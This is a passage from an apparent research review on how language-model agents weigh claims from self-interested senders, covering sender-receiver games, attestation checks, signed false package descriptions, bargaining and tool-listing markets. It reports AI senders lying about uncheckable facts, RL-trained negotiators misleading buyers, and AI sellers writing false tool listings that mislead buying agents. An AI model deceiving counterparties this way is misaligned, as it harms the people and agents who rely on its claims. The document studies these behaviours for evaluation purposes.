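which requires p to be below about 0.12. A receiver that picks two of six checkable attributes at random checks each one a third of the time, so with error-free tools the sender should tell the truth about all of them. It has no such reason to be truthful about attributes that nobody can check.

The senders followed this logic only partly. In the small game, Grok 4.1 Fast misstated uncheckable attributes by a weighted total of 0.38 and checkable ones by 0.20. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.21 and 0.04. Gemini 3 Flash misstated both kinds about equally, and GPT-4.1-mini misstated neither. A receiver therefore had good reason to trust checkable claims more when dealing with most of the senders that lied.

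### Similar accuracy at very different cost

Five models played both roles, with 90 episodes for each pairing of sender and receiver at each size of game. Mahmud and colleagues measured the receivers' reactions in three ways:

- *Skepticism* is the total weight of the claims that the receiver's final estimate departs from.
- *Wrongful disbelief*, which they call paranoia, counts only those departures where the claim was true.
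- *Pessimism* is the weighted amount by which the receiver's estimates of omitted attributes fall below their prior averages.

| Receiver | Mean payoff | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Skepticism | Wrongful disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
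| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.09 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

*Averages of the small and large games. Payoff is accuracy minus the cost of checks, apart from rounding.*

GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.09 because it spent 0.89 on checks. Believing too much does not explain the loss, since its accuracy was within 0.03 of every other model's. Only 13% of the claims it disbelieved were true, compared with 39% for GPT-5-mini, the highest earner. The payoffs therefore depend more on how economically the models checked than on how well they judged what they read.

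A model that checks a great deal can score well on accuracy without being good at estimating, because the rules give full marks for accuracy to any receiver that catches a lie with an error-free check, whatever it estimated. Once it has caught a lie, the model also has no incentive to get the remaining attributes right, so we can learn little from its later skepticism.

The skepticism measure has a more basic problem, which is that it pools checkable and uncheckable claims. Suppose a sender makes claims about all 12 attributes, and each has equal weight. A receiver that rejects only three uncheckable claims has a skepticism of 0.25, and so does one that rejects only three checkable claims, even though the first distinguishes evidence from talk roughly correctly and the second has it backward. Calculating the measure separately for the two kinds of claim, and for attributes where the sender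 does and doesn't want a high estimate, would come much closer to settling the dispute.

Disbelieving an honest sender can be harmful. *Four Bridges* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which one of four agents knows which room is fatal. In the 79 runs where the informed agent behaved honestly, 44% of the other agents who voiced doubt about its warnings entered the fatal room, compared with 21% of those who didn't. The doubters included recent models such as Claude Opus 5, which expressed skepticism 84% of the time. This association doesn't establish that doubt led agents into the room, because some models may be both more doubtful and worse at the game.

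Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi K2 Thinking had one of the two highest average payoffs as a sender (0.52) and the second lowest as a receiver. Gemini 3 Flash did well as a receiver but had the lowest payoff as a sender (0.45), because it left out much of the information it had and gave unconvincing reasons. But GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles. The correlation between the two average payoffs is about 0.3 across all five models, and it turns negative (about −0.6) only if GPT-4.1-mini is excluded. Four models are too few to establish a trade-off, especially when most of the difference between receivers comes from their spending on checks.

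### Removing the checks, or making them complete

To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk version, the sender could make claims without penalty and the receiver had no tools. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

Most changes went in the direction theory predicts. Without checks, the sender lied much more about both kinds of attribute. With full disclosure, it largely stopped inventing facts and mentioned only the favorable ones. The receiver's accuracy was highest with full disclosure, lower in the original game and lowest with cheap talk.

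Wrongful disbelief also rose as checking became weaker. A receiver that correctly ignores cheap talk will disbelieve many true claims, so this rise isn't necessarily a fault. For example, if an attribute is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 4 and the sender's message is worthless, the receiver can do no better than estimate 2 whatever the sender claims, and that estimate will differ from four-fifths of true claims.

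The sender's omissions under full disclosure don't contradict unraveling by themselves, because the sender still had to pay for each claim.

In theory, a receiver should hold an omission against the sender most under full disclosure, where naming an attribute would have proved its value, and little in the cheap-talk version, where a claim would have proved nothing. But GPT-5-mini, the receiver, was more pessimistic about omissions in the cheap-talk version. It seems to have trusted the sender less overall, without accounting for what the sender could have proved. This result comes from one pairing of models, and the pessimism score also depends on how many attributes the sender omits, so the test needs repeating with other models.

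The main tournament also gives some reason to think that models infer too little from what senders omit. In the large game, senders left out between 50% and 77% of the attributes by weight. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini had pessimism scores of −0.01, 0.00 and −0.02, so on average they used the prior for omitted attributes, as if the sender had chosen what to omit at random. Some optimism about omitted attributes is reasonable, though, when claims are costly and half of them can't be checked. A proper test would compare the models' estimates with the true values of those attributes.

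### Guidance taken from the best receivers

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve a receiver without retraining it. For each episode, they found the receiver that had earned the most against that sender. They favored episodes in which the sender had also done well, since those senders were harder to resist. They calculated how often the winning receivers checked each attribute when the sender made a claim about it, and how much of their budget they used. They put these figures in Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt, with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average.

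| Change for Grok 4.1 Fast | Small game | Large game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Cost of checks | −3.1% | −18.7% |
| Regret against the best receivers | −5.1% | −23.6% |

With the guidance, the model saved on checks but did not get better at judging claims. In the large game, an 18.7% saving on checks should have raised the payoff by about 0.05, but the payoff rose by only about 0.03. Accuracy therefore seems to have fallen by about 0.02, although Mahmud and colleagues report no loss of judgment. The guidance did not cover how much the model should believe a claim it had decided not to check.

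The test also reused messages that the senders had written for a receiver that checked more often. Senders that noticed the lower rate of checking might lie more often, which would erase some of the saving.

### Regret against the best entrant

The regret in that table is the gap between a receiver's payoff and the highest payoff any of the five receivers earned in the same episode against the same sender. Mahmud and colleagues average this gap over episodes and report it for the sender against which the receiver did worst. They describe it as a comparison with the best play observed, because nobody can calculate the best possible play in a game with open-ended language. Regret was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.20 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.86 for GPT-4.1-mini.

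Such a comparison can't detect a mistake that every entrant makes. Suppose five agents all believe the laptop seller who always writes "good", and buy. Each loses $50 per laptop on average, while an agent that ignored the seller would have lost nothing. The tournament still gives all five a perfect regret score of zero, because none did better than the others.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) distinguishes the full game from the restricted game, which contains only the strategies somebody has entered. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) notes that regret measured against an approximate best reply is only a lower bound on true regret. Strategies that are stable in the restricted game may still be unstable in the full game. In MixTalk's small game, Kimi K2 Thinking as sender and Gemini 3 Flash as receiver were best replies to each other among the models entered, but *Evaluating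 Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which the equilibrium among the entered strategies has the largest regret of all in the full game.

MixTalk's measure can also overstate how much a receiver could improve, because it picks the winner of each episode with hindsight. Suppose five receivers are equally good, and their payoffs in an episode differ only by luck. The best of the five will beat the average by about 1.16 standard deviations, and all five will appear to have regret. Luck with a standard deviation of 0.16 could produce GPT-5-mini's regret of 0.19. A receiver's real room for improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than its measured regret.

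Adding a receiver that reads no messages would help by showing the payoff without them. If attributes were independent and evenly spread from 0 to 4, a program that bought no checks and always answered 2 would earn 0.70 on attributes where the error depends on distance from the true value, and 0.20 where only an exact answer counts. With equal weight on each kind, it would earn 0.45, more than Kimi K2 Thinking's 0.38. MixTalk's attributes are correlated and its mix varies, so the actual no-message payoff could be quite different, but it would be easy to measure.

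*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses games small enough that the best choice at each step can be calculated exactly. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models repeatedly ran tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing was a mistake, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

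In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. If Sol had not taken part, a tournament would have shown no regret for any model on that choice. These models are mostly newer than MixTalk's, so the excessive checking seen in GPT-4.1-mini has not gone away. More than half of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved the next decision.

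### An assurance, a passed check and a failed one

In MixTalk, a check reveals the attribute's value. Elsewhere, a check often gives only indirect evidence, such as a certificate, and the agent has to decide what that evidence proves. Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied this in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, using an AI agent that sells an invention. The agent has to describe the invention to attract a buyer, but a buyer who learns the details could use them without paying.

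A secure deal room would remove this danger. The two sides' agents negotiate inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a computer that outsiders can't observe. If they reach no deal, the program running there deletes everything they said. The hardware can issue an *attestation*, a signed report that it is running the expected program. An agent that knows the room is secure can safely reveal everything.

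Bottazzi and Park gave ten models the same request for technical details in four versions. In the first, they told the agent that it was not in a secure room and that its messages might leak. In the second, they told it that the room was secure. The third and fourth also required the agent to verify the room's attestation with a tool, which reported success in one version and failure in the other. Each model responded to each version five times for each of ten inventions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The rooms and attestations were simulated.

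Judging the results requires knowing how strong the evidence from each message was. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the room is secure. The operator of an insecure room can type the same assurance as the operator of a secure one, so the assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the probability at 0.5. If a secure room passes the check 98% of the time and an insecure room passes 1% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 98. But if half of insecure operators fake the tool's reply, the ratio is only about 2.

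| What the agent learned | Probability the room is secure, if fakes are rare | The same, if half of insecure operators can fake a pass | Average disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the room is not secure | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.30 |
| Told it is secure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Told it is secure, check passed | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Told it is secure, check failed | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

*The probabilities are illustrative. The disclosure scores are averages over the ten models.*

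The bare assurance raised disclosure in all ten models, though only from 0.173 to 0.176 in Grok 3. Bottazzi and Park take the average increase as a sign that models are partly gullible. However, they compare the assurance with an explicit warning, and even an agent that ignored the assurance would reveal more without the warning. A fifth version that didn't mention security would show how much the assurance itself contributed. The assurance was also part of the agent's own instructions, which a model usually has more reason to trust than a message from the buyer.

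After a passed check, seven models revealed more than they had on the assurance alone, and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest increase, from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o fell from 0.75 to 0.22. On average, disclosure rose by only 0.02. How much a pass should count depends on whether the operator could have faked it, so a small response is defensible, but revealing less is not, because even an easily faked pass is no evidence that the room is insecure. At least half of the replies from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing after a pass. Perhaps being told to run a security check made these models cautious whatever the result, or perhaps they reported the result and stopped there.

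When the check failed, all ten models revealed less than they had on the assurance alone, with reductions from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4. They also revealed less than when they had been told that the room was insecure. This is sensible because an operator running an insecure room has no reason to fake a failure, so a failure is strong evidence in either column of the table. A failure also contradicts the assurance, and an operator who falsely promises security is more worrying than one who admits there is none.

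Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. Part of this asymmetry comes from the evidence, since the agent receives the result of a check as text that somebody else could have written, and only a successful result is worth faking. The disclosure scores also reflect how willing each model is to disclose in general, as well as whether it believes the room is secure. GPT-5.2 revealed 0.59 of the invention when told that the room was insecure, more than twice what Claude Opus 4.6 revealed after a successful check.

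### What a label or a signature proves

An agent can also mistake proof of who made a claim for proof that the claim is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had models choose between two software packages, where one publisher's entry falsely described the other package as abandoned or otherwise unreliable. A valid digital signature on that entry proves only who published it, but in half of the replies, the model they tested cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

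False claims succeeded far less often when the agent had a relevant fact in front of it. In a shopping version, where the agent had to choose by a displayed star rating, false claims changed only 3% to 7% of its choices. The software claims, most of which could not be checked against the listing, succeeded in 51% of decisions across 13 other models. Their success rate ranged from 0 of 24 decisions for GPT-5.5 to 88% for another model.

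Telling a model that a statement's source has no authority reduces the statement's influence but does not eliminate it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models statements that conflicted with the correct action, and changed only the label on the source. The models were told that untrusted sources had no authority over the choice, so statements from those sources should have had no effect. A conflicting statement reduced the models' support for the correct action by 2.1 on a log-odds scale when its source was labelled trusted, and still by 1.1 when its source was labelled untrusted.

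Labels had even less effect in the software test. When Louck and colleagues presented each description as the publisher's own statement, the model they tested repeated the attribution but still chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. Deleting the false sentence before the model read it reduced that number to zero.

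## When believing an interested sender costs the receiver

If laptop sellers praise every laptop, an agent that believes them loses its customer an average of $50 per purchase, while a skeptical agent buys nothing and loses nothing. But if both agents had to buy one of two laptops from these sellers, neither would have a reason to prefer one, so both would pick at random and lose $50 on average. The gullible agent trusts the sellers too much in both cases, and equally so, but this costs the customer money only when the agent is free to decline.

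Measuring credulity by the receiver's beliefs can give different results from measuring it by the receiver's losses. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and damaging if the sender could have done something else that led the receiver to a better decision. Inflated praise that every reader expects and discounts is a lie, but it deceives nobody. A receiver who ignores all messages can't be deceived either, though it may still choose badly for lack of information.

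Two market experiments from 2026 show how far the measures can diverge. In one, the side the researchers rated as credulous did better than the other side. In the other experiment, buyers lost heavily, but it is unclear whether they believed too much.

### Haggling over a bag of rice

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each side has a reservation price, which is the most the buyer should pay or the least the seller should accept. For the rice, the seller's is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00, so both can always gain from a deal. The surplus is the gap between the two prices.

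A buyer and a seller bargain for up to six rounds. In each round, both name a price and write a message at the same time. As soon as the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never trade, both get nothing.

The researchers varied whether both sides knew both reservation prices, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's price knew the range it came from. Each of five models negotiated against itself, playing both buyer and seller, with 80 negotiations per condition.

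GPT-5.2 then judged the transcripts, given both reservation prices. It rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 1 for claims that are misleading but technically true. The informed sides averaged only 1.0 to 1.3. GPT-5.2 also rated the uninformed side's credulity from 0 (ignores or questions everything) to 4 (trusts the other side even against its own interest), with 2 for critical evaluation.

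| Model | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

*Only the other side knew both reservation prices. A negotiation without a deal counts as zero.*

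The uninformed sides' credulity ratings were higher than when neither side knew the other's price (1.4 to 2.1). By that measure, misleading messages from a better-informed opponent were working. Yet the uninformed side took more than half of the surplus in every case. When both sides knew everything, buyers took 50% to 56% and sellers 43% to 50%. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, although its results come from somewhat different games.

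### Why knowing less paid

This happened mainly because of the prices the two sides named. Suppose the seller of the rice can go down to $1.80 and the buyer up to $2.40. When both know this, a typical buyer opens at about $1.87, just above the seller's limit. A buyer that knows only the seller's range typically opens about a fifth of the way up that range, at $1.38, which the seller can't accept. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides were informed. The uninformed buyers and sellers conceded more afterward but still ended with better final offers.

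The informed sides instead opened a little more gently than when both sides were informed, conceded more, and made final offers that left them worse off by 0.13 to 0.21 of the surplus. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in longer negotiations, where agents responded to what the other side valued but didn't consistently use that knowledge as leverage.

The uninformed side may therefore have won because its opponent bargained badly, rather than because it read the messages well. A buyer that took 66% of the surplus might have taken 75% if it had believed the messages less. Comparing the 66% with the buyer's payoff when no messages are sent would show how much the messages reduced its payoff.

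The researchers ran a version of this comparison with GPT-5.2. When neither side could send messages, the uninformed buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals fell from about 68% to 60%, while the uninformed seller's share hardly changed (57% and 56%). So the buyer got a larger share when the seller could send it misleading messages. But the buyer could also send messages, and it may have gained more from sending them than it lost from reading the seller's. Deleting only the informed side's messages would separate the two effects.

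### What a credulity rating measures

The ratings are also less reliable than the prices. According to GPT-5.2, uninformed buyers were 0.54 points more credulous on average than buyers in negotiations where neither side was informed. When a second model, GLM 5.2, judged the same negotiations, the difference was 0.05. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations and gave the same rating as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time.

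Even a perfectly consistent judge would not be applying a Bayesian standard. If the rice seller claims it can't go below $1.95, but every seller would claim this whatever its true limit, the buyer should keep its original estimate of $1.65, the middle of the range. A buyer that stays at $1.65 may still look trusting in the transcript because it replies politely, and one that raises its estimate to $1.90 may look skeptical because it grumbles. The scale also gives a low credulity rating to a buyer that ruthlessly pursues its own interest, so it measures toughness as well as belief.

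Asking the buyer for its estimate of the seller's limit before and after each message would be better. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) defines a listener with a prior and a posterior, but this listener assumes that what it hears is very probably true. A score based on it measures how much a message would mislead a trusting reader, which may be much more than it misled the model in the conversation.

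Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. It got much better prices in whichever role it had trained for, and its honesty ratings fell. The researchers trained sellers with two versions of the method and set them against an untrained buyer that didn't know the seller's limit:

| Training method for the seller | Change in the buyer's credulity rating | Change in the buyer's payoff, as a share of the surplus |
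|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.46 | −0.51 |
| CISPO | +0.02 | −0.66 |

*Payoffs are for negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training.*

The buyer lost more to the seller that barely changed its credulity rating. The average deal price with that seller was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so on average the buyer would have done better to walk away. The buyer had access to its own limit, and no belief about the seller's costs could justify exceeding it. Conversation still seems to have helped this seller, because 76% of its negotiations ended in a deal with messages and only 30% without them.

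### Tool listings that converge

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built a market in which they could check every claim. For each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, they took ten data-collection tools from a public store and wrote 360 questions, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. They ran every tool on every product and account in advance, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools could answer none.

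The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only a short listing for each tool under a code name. They had to pick one tool for each question and had no memory of earlier questions. Each tool had an AI seller, which rewrote its listing before each of 19 rounds. The seller had access to what its tool returned, every current listing, and the record of how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often.

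A buyer that ignored the listings would have to pick at random, so the no-message payoff is the success rate of random picking, which is 28% on the Amazon questions and 35% on the Instagram ones.

| | Vendors' own listings | After rewriting by four seller models | After rewriting by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 87–89% | 83–94% | 29–31% | 28% |
| Instagram | 74–80% | 75–93% | 40% | 35% |

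*Share of questions that the chosen tool could answer. The figures after rewriting are averages over the last five rounds.*

All five seller models added claims, including some about data their tools mostly failed to return. But when the seller was Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, buyers could still tell from the listings which tool to use. In many of these markets, buyers did better than with the vendors' own text, because the new listings named specific types of data.

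This result counts against giving free claims no weight by default. Every seller wanted to be chosen whatever its tool could do, and buyers couldn't check anything before choosing. Even so, a buyer's best response to these particular sellers was to believe most of what they wrote. A buyer that ignored their claims would have succeeded on 28% of the Amazon questions instead of about 90%.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller, buyers would have lost almost nothing by following the same rule. The sellers copied the most popular listings until most of the text was alike, and about half of the types of data they claimed were missing from the sample output they had seen. One tool was a database of sellers' contact details that could answer none of the Amazon questions. Once its listing presented it as a tool for product data, buyers picked it up to 53 times in a round. The seller twice went back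 to describing it as a contact database, and both times no buyer picked it until the seller restored the false description.

Tang and colleagues compare this outcome to cheap talk that has lost its meaning. Buyers chose the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time, and because the order was random, their choices were nearly random too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because buyers still avoided a tool whose listing honestly described some other purpose.

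### Too much belief or too little information

A perfectly rational buyer might have done no better than the one whose success fell from 89% to about 30%, so gullibility may not explain the fall. Suppose six Amazon listings make identical claims. Two are for the best tools, which can answer 92% and 83% of the questions, and four are for tools that can answer none. The listings give the buyer no way to tell the tools apart, so it can do no better than picking one at random, which succeeds 29% of the time. A buyer that expects every tool to work will earn the same as one that trusts none of them, as happened with the two agents that had to buy a laptop.

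The buyers' choices are at least consistent with this explanation. On each platform, four of the ten tools could answer few or none of the questions, but false claims had made them look about as good as the others. Random choice would have sent these four tools 40% of the questions. Buyers sent them between 25% and 40%, so there is no sign that buyers preferred them.

Tang and colleagues also reran the Amazon market after adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions, telling them to describe only what their tools return. Claude Opus 5, as the buyer, then succeeded on 94% of questions, compared with 41% in the same rounds without the sentence. So the buyer could use informative listings. The result still doesn't show what it believed when the listings were uninformative.

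One way to settle the matter would be to measure how much information the final listings contained. Tang and colleagues have released the listings and the record of what each tool could do, so a researcher could train a program to predict from the text alone which tool will answer a question, then test it on other rounds. If the program, like the buyers, succeeds about 30% of the time, the listings probably contained little useful information that the buyers hadn't already used. If it reaches 60%, the buyers missed or misjudged something. The researcher would have to remove the code names, which stayed the same throughout, because the program could otherwise use them to learn which tool is best.

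The researcher could also give buyers an alternative, such as a tool known to answer half of the questions. A buyer that expects a 29% chance of success from the listings should take the alternative. A buyer that trusts the listings will reject it, which lowers its chance of success by about 21 percentage points. Asking buyers to estimate their probability of success before each choice would detect the mistaken belief even when it doesn't lead to a worse choice.

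*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the loss from misplaced belief when a listing contains the necessary facts. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each chose between two tools for a task. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first one about 86% of the time. Picking the first one can't be a mistake in this case, since the listings gave no reason to prefer either tool.

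In other trials, one tool couldn't do the job because of a limit stated in its listing, such as a maximum of 5 MB when the task involved a 300 MB file. GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool 16% of the time when neither listing contained praise, and 51% of the time when the inadequate tool's listing contained four kinds of praise. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate rose from 0% to 21%. A buyer that compared the limit with the task would never have chosen that tool, so the increase is a loss caused by the praise. Neither model made this mistake when the limit was a region or a language.

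Wang separated numerical limits from other kinds of limits only after seeing the data, and Wang's models are much smaller than the buyers in *Toolflation*. The design would still suit a larger test because it establishes what a careful reader could have known.

The remedy depends on the market's problem. A buyer swayed by praise would do better to discount it, though in an earlier experiment of Wang's, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five. If the listings are uninformative, more skepticism won't help, and the buyer needs another source of information, such as its own past results. In the Amazon market, a buyer that remembered which code names had worked could have kept using the best tool and answered 92% of the questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool returns.

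Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes giving tools test tasks with known answers and recording their failures. In Mittal's model, good and bad providers can be told apart once a provider loses more than it gains by keeping up a false claim, much as a cost of lying makes an inflated claim informative.

### What liability and reputation change

Some losses persist after the sale because the customer never learns whether the service was the right one. A driver whose car breaks down again may not know whether the mechanic skipped a repair. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for these services, with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four consumers.

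Each consumer has a small problem or a big one with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A fixed problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stays away keeps 1.6. Without any rules, an expert earns the most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. A consumer who expects this gains 5 − *p* on average at a price of *p*, so they should go to an expert only if *p* is at most 3.4.

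In markets that lasted one round, experts with no stated objective charged about 8 for the expensive treatment, and every consumer stayed away. Under a liability rule, which obliged experts to fix the problem, they charged about 8 for either treatment. All the consumers then entered the market, because they were sure to gain 10 − 8 = 2. The experts still overcharged for cheap treatments when they could. Liability protected consumers from paying for a treatment that didn't work, but it didn't make the experts honest or the consumers better at judging honesty.

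A third rule, verifiability, made experts charge for the treatment they gave. Consumers could then infer an expert's incentives from its prices, but GPT-5.1 seems to have responded mainly to how high the prices were. Experts told to maximize their own payoff charged on average 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. Both prices bring a profit of 3, so these experts had no reason to choose the wrong treatment, yet no consumer entered. Experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Consumers should have expected to get it every time and to gain only 1, but all of them entered.

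Both decisions were wrong according to equilibrium theory. But avoiding the first group was right in practice, because those experts generally planned to cheat even though it earned them nothing extra.

Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds, with and without labels that let consumers recognize an expert they had used before. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem of participation. Competition brought prices down and most consumers entered, but experts without instructions to care about consumers went on cheating. In markets without verifiability, reputation appeared to help or hurt consumers depending on the experts' instructions:

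| Experts' instructions | Consumer's average payoff per round without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| No stated objective | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The first row is probably weak evidence about reputation. These experts gave the cheap treatment for essentially every big problem in both conditions, at average prices of 3.9 and 4.1. Since they behaved so similarly, the payoffs imply that 69% of paying consumers had small problems in the markets without reputation and 48% in those with it. If the share had been half in both, as the design intended, consumers would have averaged about 1.2 and 1.1, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out of the market.

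In the second row, reputation did change what experts did. The share of big problems that got the cheap treatment fell from almost 100% to 87%. In an earlier experiment with people, it fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 64%. But the consumers who earned 2.5 in the first row had accepted a bad bet and been lucky, so a receiver's earnings can hide a poor decision or make it look worse than it was.
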